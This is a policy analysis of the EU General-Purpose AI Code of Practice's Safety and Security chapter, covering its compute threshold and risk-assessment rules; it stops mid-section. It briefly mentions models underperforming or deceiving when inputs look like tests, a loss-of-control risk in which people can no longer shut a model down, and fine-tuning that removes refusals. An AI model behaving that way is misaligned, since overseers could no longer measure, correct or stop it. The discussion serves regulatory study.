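# The Safety and Security Chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: Capability Triggers Combined with Standing Obligations

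## Two ways of regulating AI and the legal basis of the chapter

The Safety and Security chapter is one of three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It concerns the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI across the Union, classifies the most powerful general-purpose models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and places additional duties on their providers (the companies that place them on the EU market). The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the chapter describes one way of meeting them in forty pages. A provider that signs the Code (a signatory) commits to following that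 approach under the supervision of the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models.

The chapter combines two older ways of regulating AI. Under the first, a duty begins when a model is found to have a dangerous capability. Under the second, duties apply all the time and concern qualities such as robustness or accountability. Each approach has a known weakness. Using both might allow the standing duties to address risks that the capability tests miss, or it might leave the chapter with both weaknesses.

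### Dangerous capabilities and good qualities

AI companies developed the first approach themselves. In a frontier safety policy, a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and states what it will do once one of its models has them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early example, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The original version required stricter security and stricter release conditions after certain findings, such as that a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Under a rule of this kind, called a capability trigger, a duty or decision follows only once someone finds that a model can do a specified thing.

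The best-known European statement of the second approach is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed to advise it. The guidelines list seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. These apply equally to a simple tool for sorting job applications and to a frontier model, regardless of capability test results. Requirements of this type are property-style obligations, meaning duties to show that a model or the organisation behind it has a stated quality.

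The two approaches differ when a provider has to supply proof. A provider that wants to release a model without the safeguards that go with a biological-weapons threshold must show that the model lacks the capability or that something contains it. Suppose evaluators give the model a series of problems from laboratory work, and it fails them. The model may be unable to solve them, the evaluators may have given it too little computing time or the wrong tools, or it may perform worse when its input looks like a test. To address the last two possibilities, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to use techniques that minimise under-elicitation (a failure to bring out the most that a model can do) and deception during the test.

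A pass is therefore much stronger evidence about a model's capability than a fail. A model that solves the problems under fair conditions has the capability. If it fails, the provider has learned only that these evaluators, with this much effort, did not get it to succeed. Proof of containment is limited in the same way, because it consists of people trying and failing to break the safeguards. The characteristic weakness of capability triggers is that they do not activate when testers miss a capability.

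Company policies also had a more ordinary problem when the Code appeared, which is that a trigger a company writes for itself can be vague or go untested. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, summarised recent reviews of AI companies' risk management and reported that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept. Fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and even those tests appeared to lack validity. These findings are weak evidence about whether a well-specified trigger would work.

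Proof that a quality is present is often easier to inspect. For example, one of the chapter's security measures is a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), which an outside reviewer can compare with the machines. It is harder to decide how much of a quality, such as robustness, is enough. The chapter usually requires what is "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative still. "Best practice" in turn means whatever providers of such models accept as working best, so the supervised companies help set the standard they are judged by. The characteristic weakness of property-style obligations is that a provider can show every quality on the list and still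 release a dangerous model, because no item on the list has a level at which release must stop.

On paper, the two approaches complement each other. Capability triggers supply the stopping point that lists of qualities lack. Standing duties such as monitoring and incident reporting continue after a model passes a test, so they offer a second chance to notice a capability the test missed. But the two approaches are not independent. For example, the chapter allows a signatory to phase in security measures as a model's capabilities grow, so a provider that underestimates those capabilities will also protect the model too lightly. The triggers also rely on some of the same open-ended terms as the standing duties. The provider itself defines the capability levels that help determine whether a model may go ahead. These levels must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not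 yet reached, but the chapter's only guidance on where to set them is that they must be "appropriate".

### From Article 55 to the Code

The duties themselves are in Article 55 of the AI Act. Its first paragraph, which RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces in part, contains four of them:

- Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing.
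- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they come from the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use.
- Keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay.
- Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

All four are standing duties. The Act does have a capability trigger, but it only determines which models are subject to these duties. A model is covered if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 55 sets no further threshold for covered models and has no rule on when a provider must hold a model back. The chapter adds both. It allows a signatory to proceed only if the signatory determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The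 only legal basis it cites for this rule is Article 55(1), and the rule can hardly rest on any duty in that paragraph other than the duty to assess and mitigate.

The European Commission claims in its questions and answers on the final Code that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. This is plausible for the core of the rule, since a provider that releases a model while it considers the risk unacceptable has not mitigated that risk in any ordinary sense. Under the chapter, signatories also define measurable capability tiers and estimate when their next model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It is less obvious that Article 55 already requires either of these. They are better read as one method of doing what the Act requires, and a provider outside the Code could propose a different method and argue that it works as well.

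Under the second paragraph of Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with these duties until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor such a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. The Code is therefore a temporary measure under the Act, although it could last a long time.

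Article 56 sets the rules for codes of practice. Under the 2024 text (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), the AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their assessment. (Article 53 contains the lighter documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose providers more widely.) The Commission may also approve a code by implementing act, a binding legal measure that gives the code "general validity" within the Union. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union have since amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

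Two other provisions of Article 56 shaped the chapter. Under one, measures should be proportionate to the risks, and the drafters turned this into a principle that scrutiny and reporting detail should increase with the size of the risk. Under the other, reporting commitments should reflect differences in size between participants, so smaller companies may submit less detailed reports.

### Who wrote the chapter

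The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the text, which the Commission did not write itself. The process began in July 2024 and involved over 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states. By the Commission's count, the experts worked through three rounds of consultation, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

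Nine of the thirteen are named on the Safety and Security chapter. The three chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist; and Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament. The six vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Anka Reuel, Alexander Zacherl, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung.

Three drafts preceded the final version. The chairs presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March 2025 and took comments until the end of that month. The final text came out in July, 23 days before providers' duties under the Act began to apply on 2 August 2025. This was more than two months after the original deadline, according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*.

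The law firm Paul, Weiss observed that the late revisions also left the final Code with less detail on what a company's risk framework should contain and more weight on general principles. Under one of these principles, the commitments should be read in whatever way best serves the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This helps when a new kind of model appears that the drafters did not foresee. It also makes it harder for a provider to know in advance whether it has done enough, and for a supervisor to prove that it has not.

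In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards. They also described difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints, and said they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties.

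Their praise is a self-assessment made at publication, before any signatory had worked under the final text. The closest thing to outside support is CSET's judgment that the chapter's measures were significantly more rigorous and comprehensive than companies' practice at the time. CSET also found that practice poor, so its judgment supports the view that the chapter raised the standard but leaves open whether the new standard is high enough.

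### What adherence proves

Commentators disagreed from the start about the legal effect of signing the Code. CSET described the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", which it took to mean that EU regulators will assume that signatories who adhere to the Code comply with the Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that the Code provides no legal certainty.

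The wording of the Act contradicts CSET here. Under a presumption of conformity, if a company meets the standard, the authority has the burden of showing that the company still does not comply. Article 55(2), as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, attaches this presumption to harmonised standards, but provides only that companies may "rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. In the chapter's first specific objective, its drafters, Samwald and colleagues, describe the Code as a guiding document for demonstrating compliance and add that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it.

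Adhering to the Code still has practical benefits. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods. The Commission also says in its questions and answers that, for signatories, it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. This describes how the Commission intends to use its powers but does not change them. If a signatory followed every measure and the AI Office still found that it had left a serious systemic risk unmitigated, the Code would not prevent a finding that the company had breached Article 55. A company that never signs has the same duties and must explain from scratch how it meets them.

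The Commission and the AI Board formally endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. Both found it to be an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). The Commission gave its assessment in an opinion, a lesser instrument than the implementing act that would have given the Code general validity. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025), the Commission concluded in the opinion that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The opinion does not rule out a later reassessment.

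Under Article 56, a code is "adequate" if it covers the legal obligations, so the finding is about the Code's text and does not establish that any company's model is safe. CADE also reports that the Commission noted the absence of formal key performance indicators, the measurable targets that Article 56 envisages for codes of practice, and considered the reporting commitments sufficient for the time being. That judgement is defensible for a first version in a young field, but it means that the Code came into use without an agreed measure of success. Evidence that it works has to come from signatories' reports about themselves and the AI Office's assessment of those reports.

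### The ten commitments

Ten of the Code's twelve commitments belong to this chapter. Commitment 4 is the closest to a pure capability trigger, since signatories define systemic risk tiers by what a model can do and go ahead only if they determine that the risk is acceptable. Four commitments are property-style obligations. Commitment 2 requires a structured process for identifying risks, Commitment 8 requires clear responsibilities, adequate resources and a healthy risk culture, Commitment 9 requires signatories to track and report serious incidents (the incident triggers the report, whatever the tests found), and Commitment 10 requires records and, where necessary, published summaries. The remaining five combine both approaches. Commitment 1 requires a Framework, the company-wide document on how a signatory manages systemic risk, which must be state of the art and contain the tiers. Evaluations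 under Commitment 3 must be scientifically rigorous, and the tiers depend on their findings. Commitment 5 requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attack, and the Framework sets out which safeguards each tier needs. Commitment 6 requires adequate security but exempts a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. Commitment 7 requires a Model Report, which justifies to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, for every model a signatory places on the market. The signatory must update the report when a material change in capabilities undermines that justification.

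## Which models are covered: the training-compute presumption

Under Article 51, a model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is hard to apply because the Act does not specify which models to compare with or which tests to run, and a company still planning a training run has no model to test. The legislators therefore added a criterion that providers can calculate themselves. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual sums and multiplications a computer performs).

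### Notification, objection and designation

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. This duty can arise before training starts. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider notifies the Commission. If it is lower, the provider keeps monitoring its use of compute in case later work takes the model above the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

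The provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. It may claim that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, citing actual or forecast benchmark results. It may also claim that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, but the European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because they are part of the mitigation that Article 55 already requires. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

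Low test scores help a provider that wants to leave the class, and weak testing produces low scores. The guidelines advise providers to submit details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tool use, which the Commission can compare with the scores. The guidelines do not specify how hard the provider must try to bring out the model's abilities.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output, according to Prighter's reprint, *Annex XIII*. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. A model with a very large user base might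 therefore qualify because of its reach, even if others are more capable. Six months after a designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no matching right to the provider of a model that entered the class through the compute presumption and has since fallen behind the frontier.

The Act and the guidelines differ on models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Under the Act, the duty to notify depends on whether a model has high-impact capabilities, however much compute the provider used. In the guidelines, the Commission currently recognises only two triggers for the duty, which are crossing 10^25 operations and making a large enough modification to a model already in the class. If a company used 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model that equalled the best available, the model would meet the definition in Article 51, but on the Commission's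 reading the company would not have to report it, and the AI Office would have to find out some other way.

### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of 6 arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the model is presumed to be covered. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is too few for the presumption to apply. The presumption would apply to the smaller model if its provider trained it on about 24 trillion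 tokens.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so multiplying by the full number would overstate their compute. Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the hours of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one example, the Commission assumes an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations.

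Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A provider that reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might have used anything from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, so a model near the threshold could fall on either side of it. The 70-billion-parameter model stays below the threshold even at the top of its range.

Under the general rule in the guidelines, providers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the final training run and any fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after pre-training. They also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data (text that another model wrote), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. A provider that starts from the weights (parameters) of an already trained model adds the compute that produced them.

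Providers need not count compute used for evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), failed experiments whose results they discard, or research that only teaches their staff better methods. They also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The exclusion that matters most for the threshold applies to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The compute that trained the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total.

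### Modified models

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If later fine-tuning raises the total training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations, the model is covered from that point.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 4 × 10^24 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. A company that crosses the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk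 model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself.

Compute can also add up across companies. Suppose a second company takes the 70-billion-parameter model, which is below the threshold, and trains it further with 4 × 10^24 operations, well over a third of the original amount. The compute used to train the original model also counts, so the total is about 1.03 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply to the modified model.

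The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark. It justifies the rule on the grounds that a modification of that size makes the original provider's risk assessment unreliable. This reasoning works for large additions of skill, but it does not cover small changes that make a model more dangerous, such as fine-tuning it to stop refusing harmful requests, which may take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The guidelines allow for such cases because the one-third figure is only indicative and the actual test includes whether systemic risk changes significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, presents the one-third figure as the condition itself, so companies that read only the FAQ would conclude that a small modification can never make them providers.

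### What has changed since 2025

The Act's figure has not changed since 2024. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026 and marks the Omnibus amendments, still gives 10^25 and marks no change to the article. The Omnibus also did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The official page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a publication date of 18 July 2025 and lists no later version.

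The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act (a measure that changes limited parts of a law) when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

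### Three thresholds that are easy to confuse

News reports and company statements often refer to "the threshold" of the AI Act. Three different ones affect a signatory.

| Threshold | Who sets it | What it measures | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | The Act, which the Commission can amend | Operations used in training | Whether the provider must notify and is presumed to be covered |
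| "Match or exceed" | The Act's definition, which moves with the frontier | Capabilities compared with the most advanced models | Whether the model really belongs in the class |
| Systemic risk tiers | The provider, in its Framework | What the model can do, in measurable terms | Whether the provider may proceed, together with its other criteria |

The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example crosses the 10^25 FLOP training-compute threshold, so its provider must notify the Commission. If the best models are far more capable by then, the provider can argue that its model no longer matches them. If the argument fails, the provider applies its risk tiers, which might, for instance, describe how much the model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. The provider can't tell which tier the model has reached from the fact that it crossed the compute threshold.

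The comparison with other models also fits poorly with the tiers. The European Commission states that the threshold for high-impact capabilities is not fixed and is expected to rise as models improve. But a dangerous capability does not become harmless when other models surpass it. A model could give substantial help with a weapon and still leave the class because it is no longer among the most advanced. Its provider would then have no duty under Article 55 to apply the tiers that describe this danger. The fixed compute line partly protects against this, because it keeps such a model in the class unless the provider successfully argues that it should leave. Raising the line to follow the frontier would remove that protection.

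### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The Commission's guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but neither they nor Recital 111 quantifies how imperfect it is among frontier models. The worked examples in the guidelines involve much smaller models, of roughly one billion parameters, and are useful mainly for showing what compute measures. One model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. Another, with only 600 million, took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. Compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data, but not the quality of the data or how well the training method worked.

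Better methods therefore weaken the proxy over time. If researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the compute, the next model as good as the 1.2 × 10^25 example needs only 6 × 10^24, and the presumption no longer applies. A company could even release a more capable successor that took less compute to train. If the company builds the successor from the old model's weights, the compute used to train those weights still counts, but a fresh pre-training run starts the count from zero. Article 51 names algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold.

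Distillation opens a larger gap. Suppose a provider uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens to imitate it. Training the smaller model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The provider adds the compute used to generate any non-public training text, but not the 5 × 10^25 operations used to train the large model. The smaller model may well be weaker than the large one, but the reported total doesn't show how much capability it inherited. A distilled model is arguably part of the large model's lifecycle, and so already in the class, because the guidelines mention distillation as a technique that blurs where one model ends. However, their annex explicitly excludes the large model's training compute, which suggests otherwise, since the exclusion would serve little purpose if every distilled model shared the large model's status.

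The compute total in the guidelines covers only work to improve the model before deployment, so it leaves out compute used after release. Some models work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and often do better on hard problems when they have more time, but a model's total is the same whether it reasons for a second or an hour. Connecting the model to a web browser or a program that runs code does not change the total either. The European Commission can still designate such models under Annex XIII, and in an FAQ on AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as answer questions), it confirms that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

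These gaps let capable models escape the presumption, but the threshold can also catch models that are no longer exceptional. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months and that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. The chapter's drafters had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the duties. Both figures can be right, because one company may release several models, but the AI Office would still have many more models to supervise.

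One argument for using compute is that a provider knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. Recital 111 also notes that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release. Compute is also harder to understate than capability, because a training run leaves records of chips, hours and electricity that a supervisor can ask to see, whereas a careless evaluation makes a model look weaker than it is. No capability test offers both advantages. The threshold only selects the models whose providers must look more closely, so it does not have to establish whether a model is safe.

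This defence is stronger for the models that the threshold covers unnecessarily than for those it misses. The provider of an unremarkable model above the threshold faces paperwork and can contest the classification, but a frontier-level model below it undergoes none of the chapter's evaluations unless its provider volunteers or the Commission designates it. Compute is a good first filter if designation works as the second. To designate a model, however, the AI Office needs evidence about its capabilities, and the provider has no duty to send that evidence on the Commission's reading.

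## Which risks must be assessed

Under Commitment 2, every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class must assess four risks that the drafters chose: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other systemic risks that its model might pose. Most of the public argument over the list was about this second group, which may or may not include discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to democracy.

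### How a signatory identifies risks

The signatory first lists the risks that could stem from its model and that fall under five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These types come from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Safety and Security Chapter gives examples that the signatory must draw on, including major accidents, harm to public mental health, discrimination, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The signatory also considers what it knows about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

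It then analyses each candidate. Appendix 1.2 names three "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk, all from the Act's definition:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market.
- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, for instance through the products that other companies build on the model.

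Six more characteristics are only "contributing": a risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate harm.

Suppose recruitment firms across Europe build their software on one model, and the model rates applicants with foreign names lower. Discrimination is a fundamental-rights risk, so it goes on the list of candidates. The impact could well be significant, and it spreads along the value chain because every product built on the model may inherit the same bias. But the first characteristic requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider can argue that this one is not, because much older and weaker models also discriminate, and drop it from the list. A stricter reviewer might answer that firms trust this model with hiring decisions only because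 it is so capable. Appendix 1.2 repeats the Act's words "specific to" without settling which of them is right. In cases of doubt, signatories are to interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and of the Act's definition, which contains the same words.

For every risk that remains, the signatory writes scenarios describing how it could lead to harm. The March 2025 draft required at least one scenario per risk, including the path to harm and its sources. The final text requires only "appropriate" scenarios and lets the signatory decide how many to write and how detailed to make them.

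### Two tracks

The four specified risks do not go through this analysis because the drafters have already decided that they are systemic. Appendix 1.4 defines them broadly. The CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks, and it includes making weapons easier to obtain or more destructive. Cyber offence concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, which a model might enable by finding software vulnerabilities automatically or writing the code to exploit them. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

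Signatories follow the same steps for the four risks the Code specifies and for any others they identify: they analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and mitigate it if it is not. To decide whether a specified risk is acceptable, they must define risk tiers based on what the model can do. For other risks, tiers are the default, but signatories may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a provider that identified hiring discrimination as a systemic risk might set a maximum difference in ratings between otherwise identical applications.

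Once a risk is on the second track, the provider must therefore keep to the limit it set. If the provider in this example exceeded that limit, it could not proceed with the model until it had reduced the risk. This gives a provider a reason to conclude at the identification stage that discrimination is not a systemic risk, because no limit would then apply to it. The provider must describe its identification process to the AI Office, but the chapter does not expressly require it to list each candidate risk it rejected and explain why.

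### Where bias, reliability and explainability went

Several qualities from the 2019 ethics guidelines reappear in a different role in Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues define these sources as factors that might give rise to such a risk, alone or in combination. The model propensities listed include discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate" (to state falsehoods fluently). The other sources include a lack of appropriate explainability or transparency, the level of human oversight and how easily someone can remove the model's safeguards.

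A developer following the guidelines would ask whether its system is fair, reliable and explainable, while a signatory applying Appendix 1.3 asks whether unfairness, unreliability or opacity could contribute to a systemic risk. The appendix sets no minimum level of fairness or explainability for every model. If a model sometimes invents legal citations, its provider has no duty under Commitment 2 to show that it has become reliable. But the provider has to consider the model's unreliability if companies use it to operate power grids, because that unreliability may be the source of a risk to critical infrastructure.

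This choice is defensible in a chapter about systemic risk, because an ordinary defect in a model does not endanger the Union. But it makes the chapter's standing duties narrower than the familiar vocabulary suggests. They concern the provider's process, security and records far more than the model's everyday qualities.

### From the third draft to the final text

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) and the final chapter (July 2025) list the same four compulsory risks but treat all other risks differently.

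| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory risks | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | The same four |
| Other risks | A list "for potential consideration" | Five types of risk, from which the signatory must compile candidates |
| Condition for including another risk | Reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Identified through an analysis in which specificity is one of three essential characteristics |
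| Capability tiers | Compulsory for the four, optional for the rest | Compulsory for the four, and the default for the rest |

The final text also names more sources of risk related to fundamental rights. It adds capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" and now gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of misalignment with human values. Critics of the third draft thus gained a requirement that providers look for risks to fundamental rights. Providers do not have to conclude that there are any, because a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, the condition those critics most disliked.

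### The dispute over the list

Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, were among the first to protest. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, they told the responsible Commission vice-president that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", and that this was never the intention of the political agreement. This was an overstatement, since the draft said signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk that was foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. But the drafters' own notes encouraged this reading by describing the additional risks as ones "that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

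The negotiators' main legal argument was that the drafters had confused how a model enters the class with what its provider must then assess. High capability is one way for a model to enter, but once it is there, they argued, its provider must assess all the systemic risks it poses, whether or not these come from its most advanced abilities. The Act's definition counts against this argument, because it describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, words that the letter does not quote. Recital 110, which explains the Act's purpose, supports the argument by listing harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models could pose. The Commission's power to designate a model for its impact also supports it, because on the strict reading such a model might pose no systemic risk outside the specified four, and designating it would achieve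 little.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) challenged the strict reading by that reading's own criteria. The digital rights organisation cited research in which larger language models showed more prejudice against speakers of African-American English, even though they processed the dialect better. If that pattern holds in the most advanced models, some discrimination grows with capability. That alone would not show that the risk is specific to those models, because growing with capability is only a contributing characteristic.

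The drafters' second reason was that, although they called the omitted risks serious, they thought other laws dealt with them better, including the AI Act's rules on finished AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT reviewed each of these laws. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no such assessment. How the GDPR applies to a trained model depends on the individual case. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require a company to manage the risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system, and CDT argued that these don't include bias in the underlying model.

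A company that builds recruitment software on a general-purpose model can test the results, correct them or switch to another model, but it usually cannot retrain the model. If fifty companies build on the same model, all fifty have to find and correct the same fault. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators check for safety once rather than in every vehicle built around them. The comparison works best for faults that appear in most uses of a model, and less well for harms that depend on what a particular product does.

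*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from CDT, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories, pointed out that under the third draft, outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified, so any risk the provider left out would also escape independent review. The letter also responded to a third argument for the draft, that building on the safety frameworks companies already used would make compliance easy. The signatories found that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material, so a list based on existing practice would repeat those omissions.

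Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected to the compulsory risks themselves. Its comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, called them a "fundamental issue" that would exclude smaller developers and researchers. Part of its concern, set out in earlier comments on the first draft, was that work on these risks would draw resources away from dangers with better evidence behind them, or push those dangers into tests of the model alone, which ignore how people use it. CDT (2024) also complained that the first draft favoured theoretical safety risks over documented harms, but it wanted more rights-related risks on the compulsory list, while Hugging Face doubted that a list of model-level risks was the right tool. Both were judging the evidence as it stood in late 2024, and a risk with no documented cases may still deserve assessment if a single case would be catastrophic.

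The chairs and vice-chairs widened the search for risks but kept their narrow reading of the duties. In their statement on the final *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to declare that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If the Commission did so, a provider could reject most rights-related risks with little argument. Signatories would still have a standing duty to report serious incidents, which include infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider may have to report a harm that it had earlier decided it need not assess.

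In November 2026 the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors advised the Commission in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They recommended effective enforcement of the AI Act and stronger testing of highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses, while always safeguarding fundamental rights. Their advice concerns how strictly the EU should supervise AI and does not resolve the dispute over whether the list of compulsory risks should be short or long.

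### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the specified risk that fits the chapter's method least well. One person with a capable model might be able to carry out a biological attack, so it makes sense to base tiers on what the model can do for that person. The harm from manipulation depends much more on how many people interact with the model, who they are and what they are deciding.

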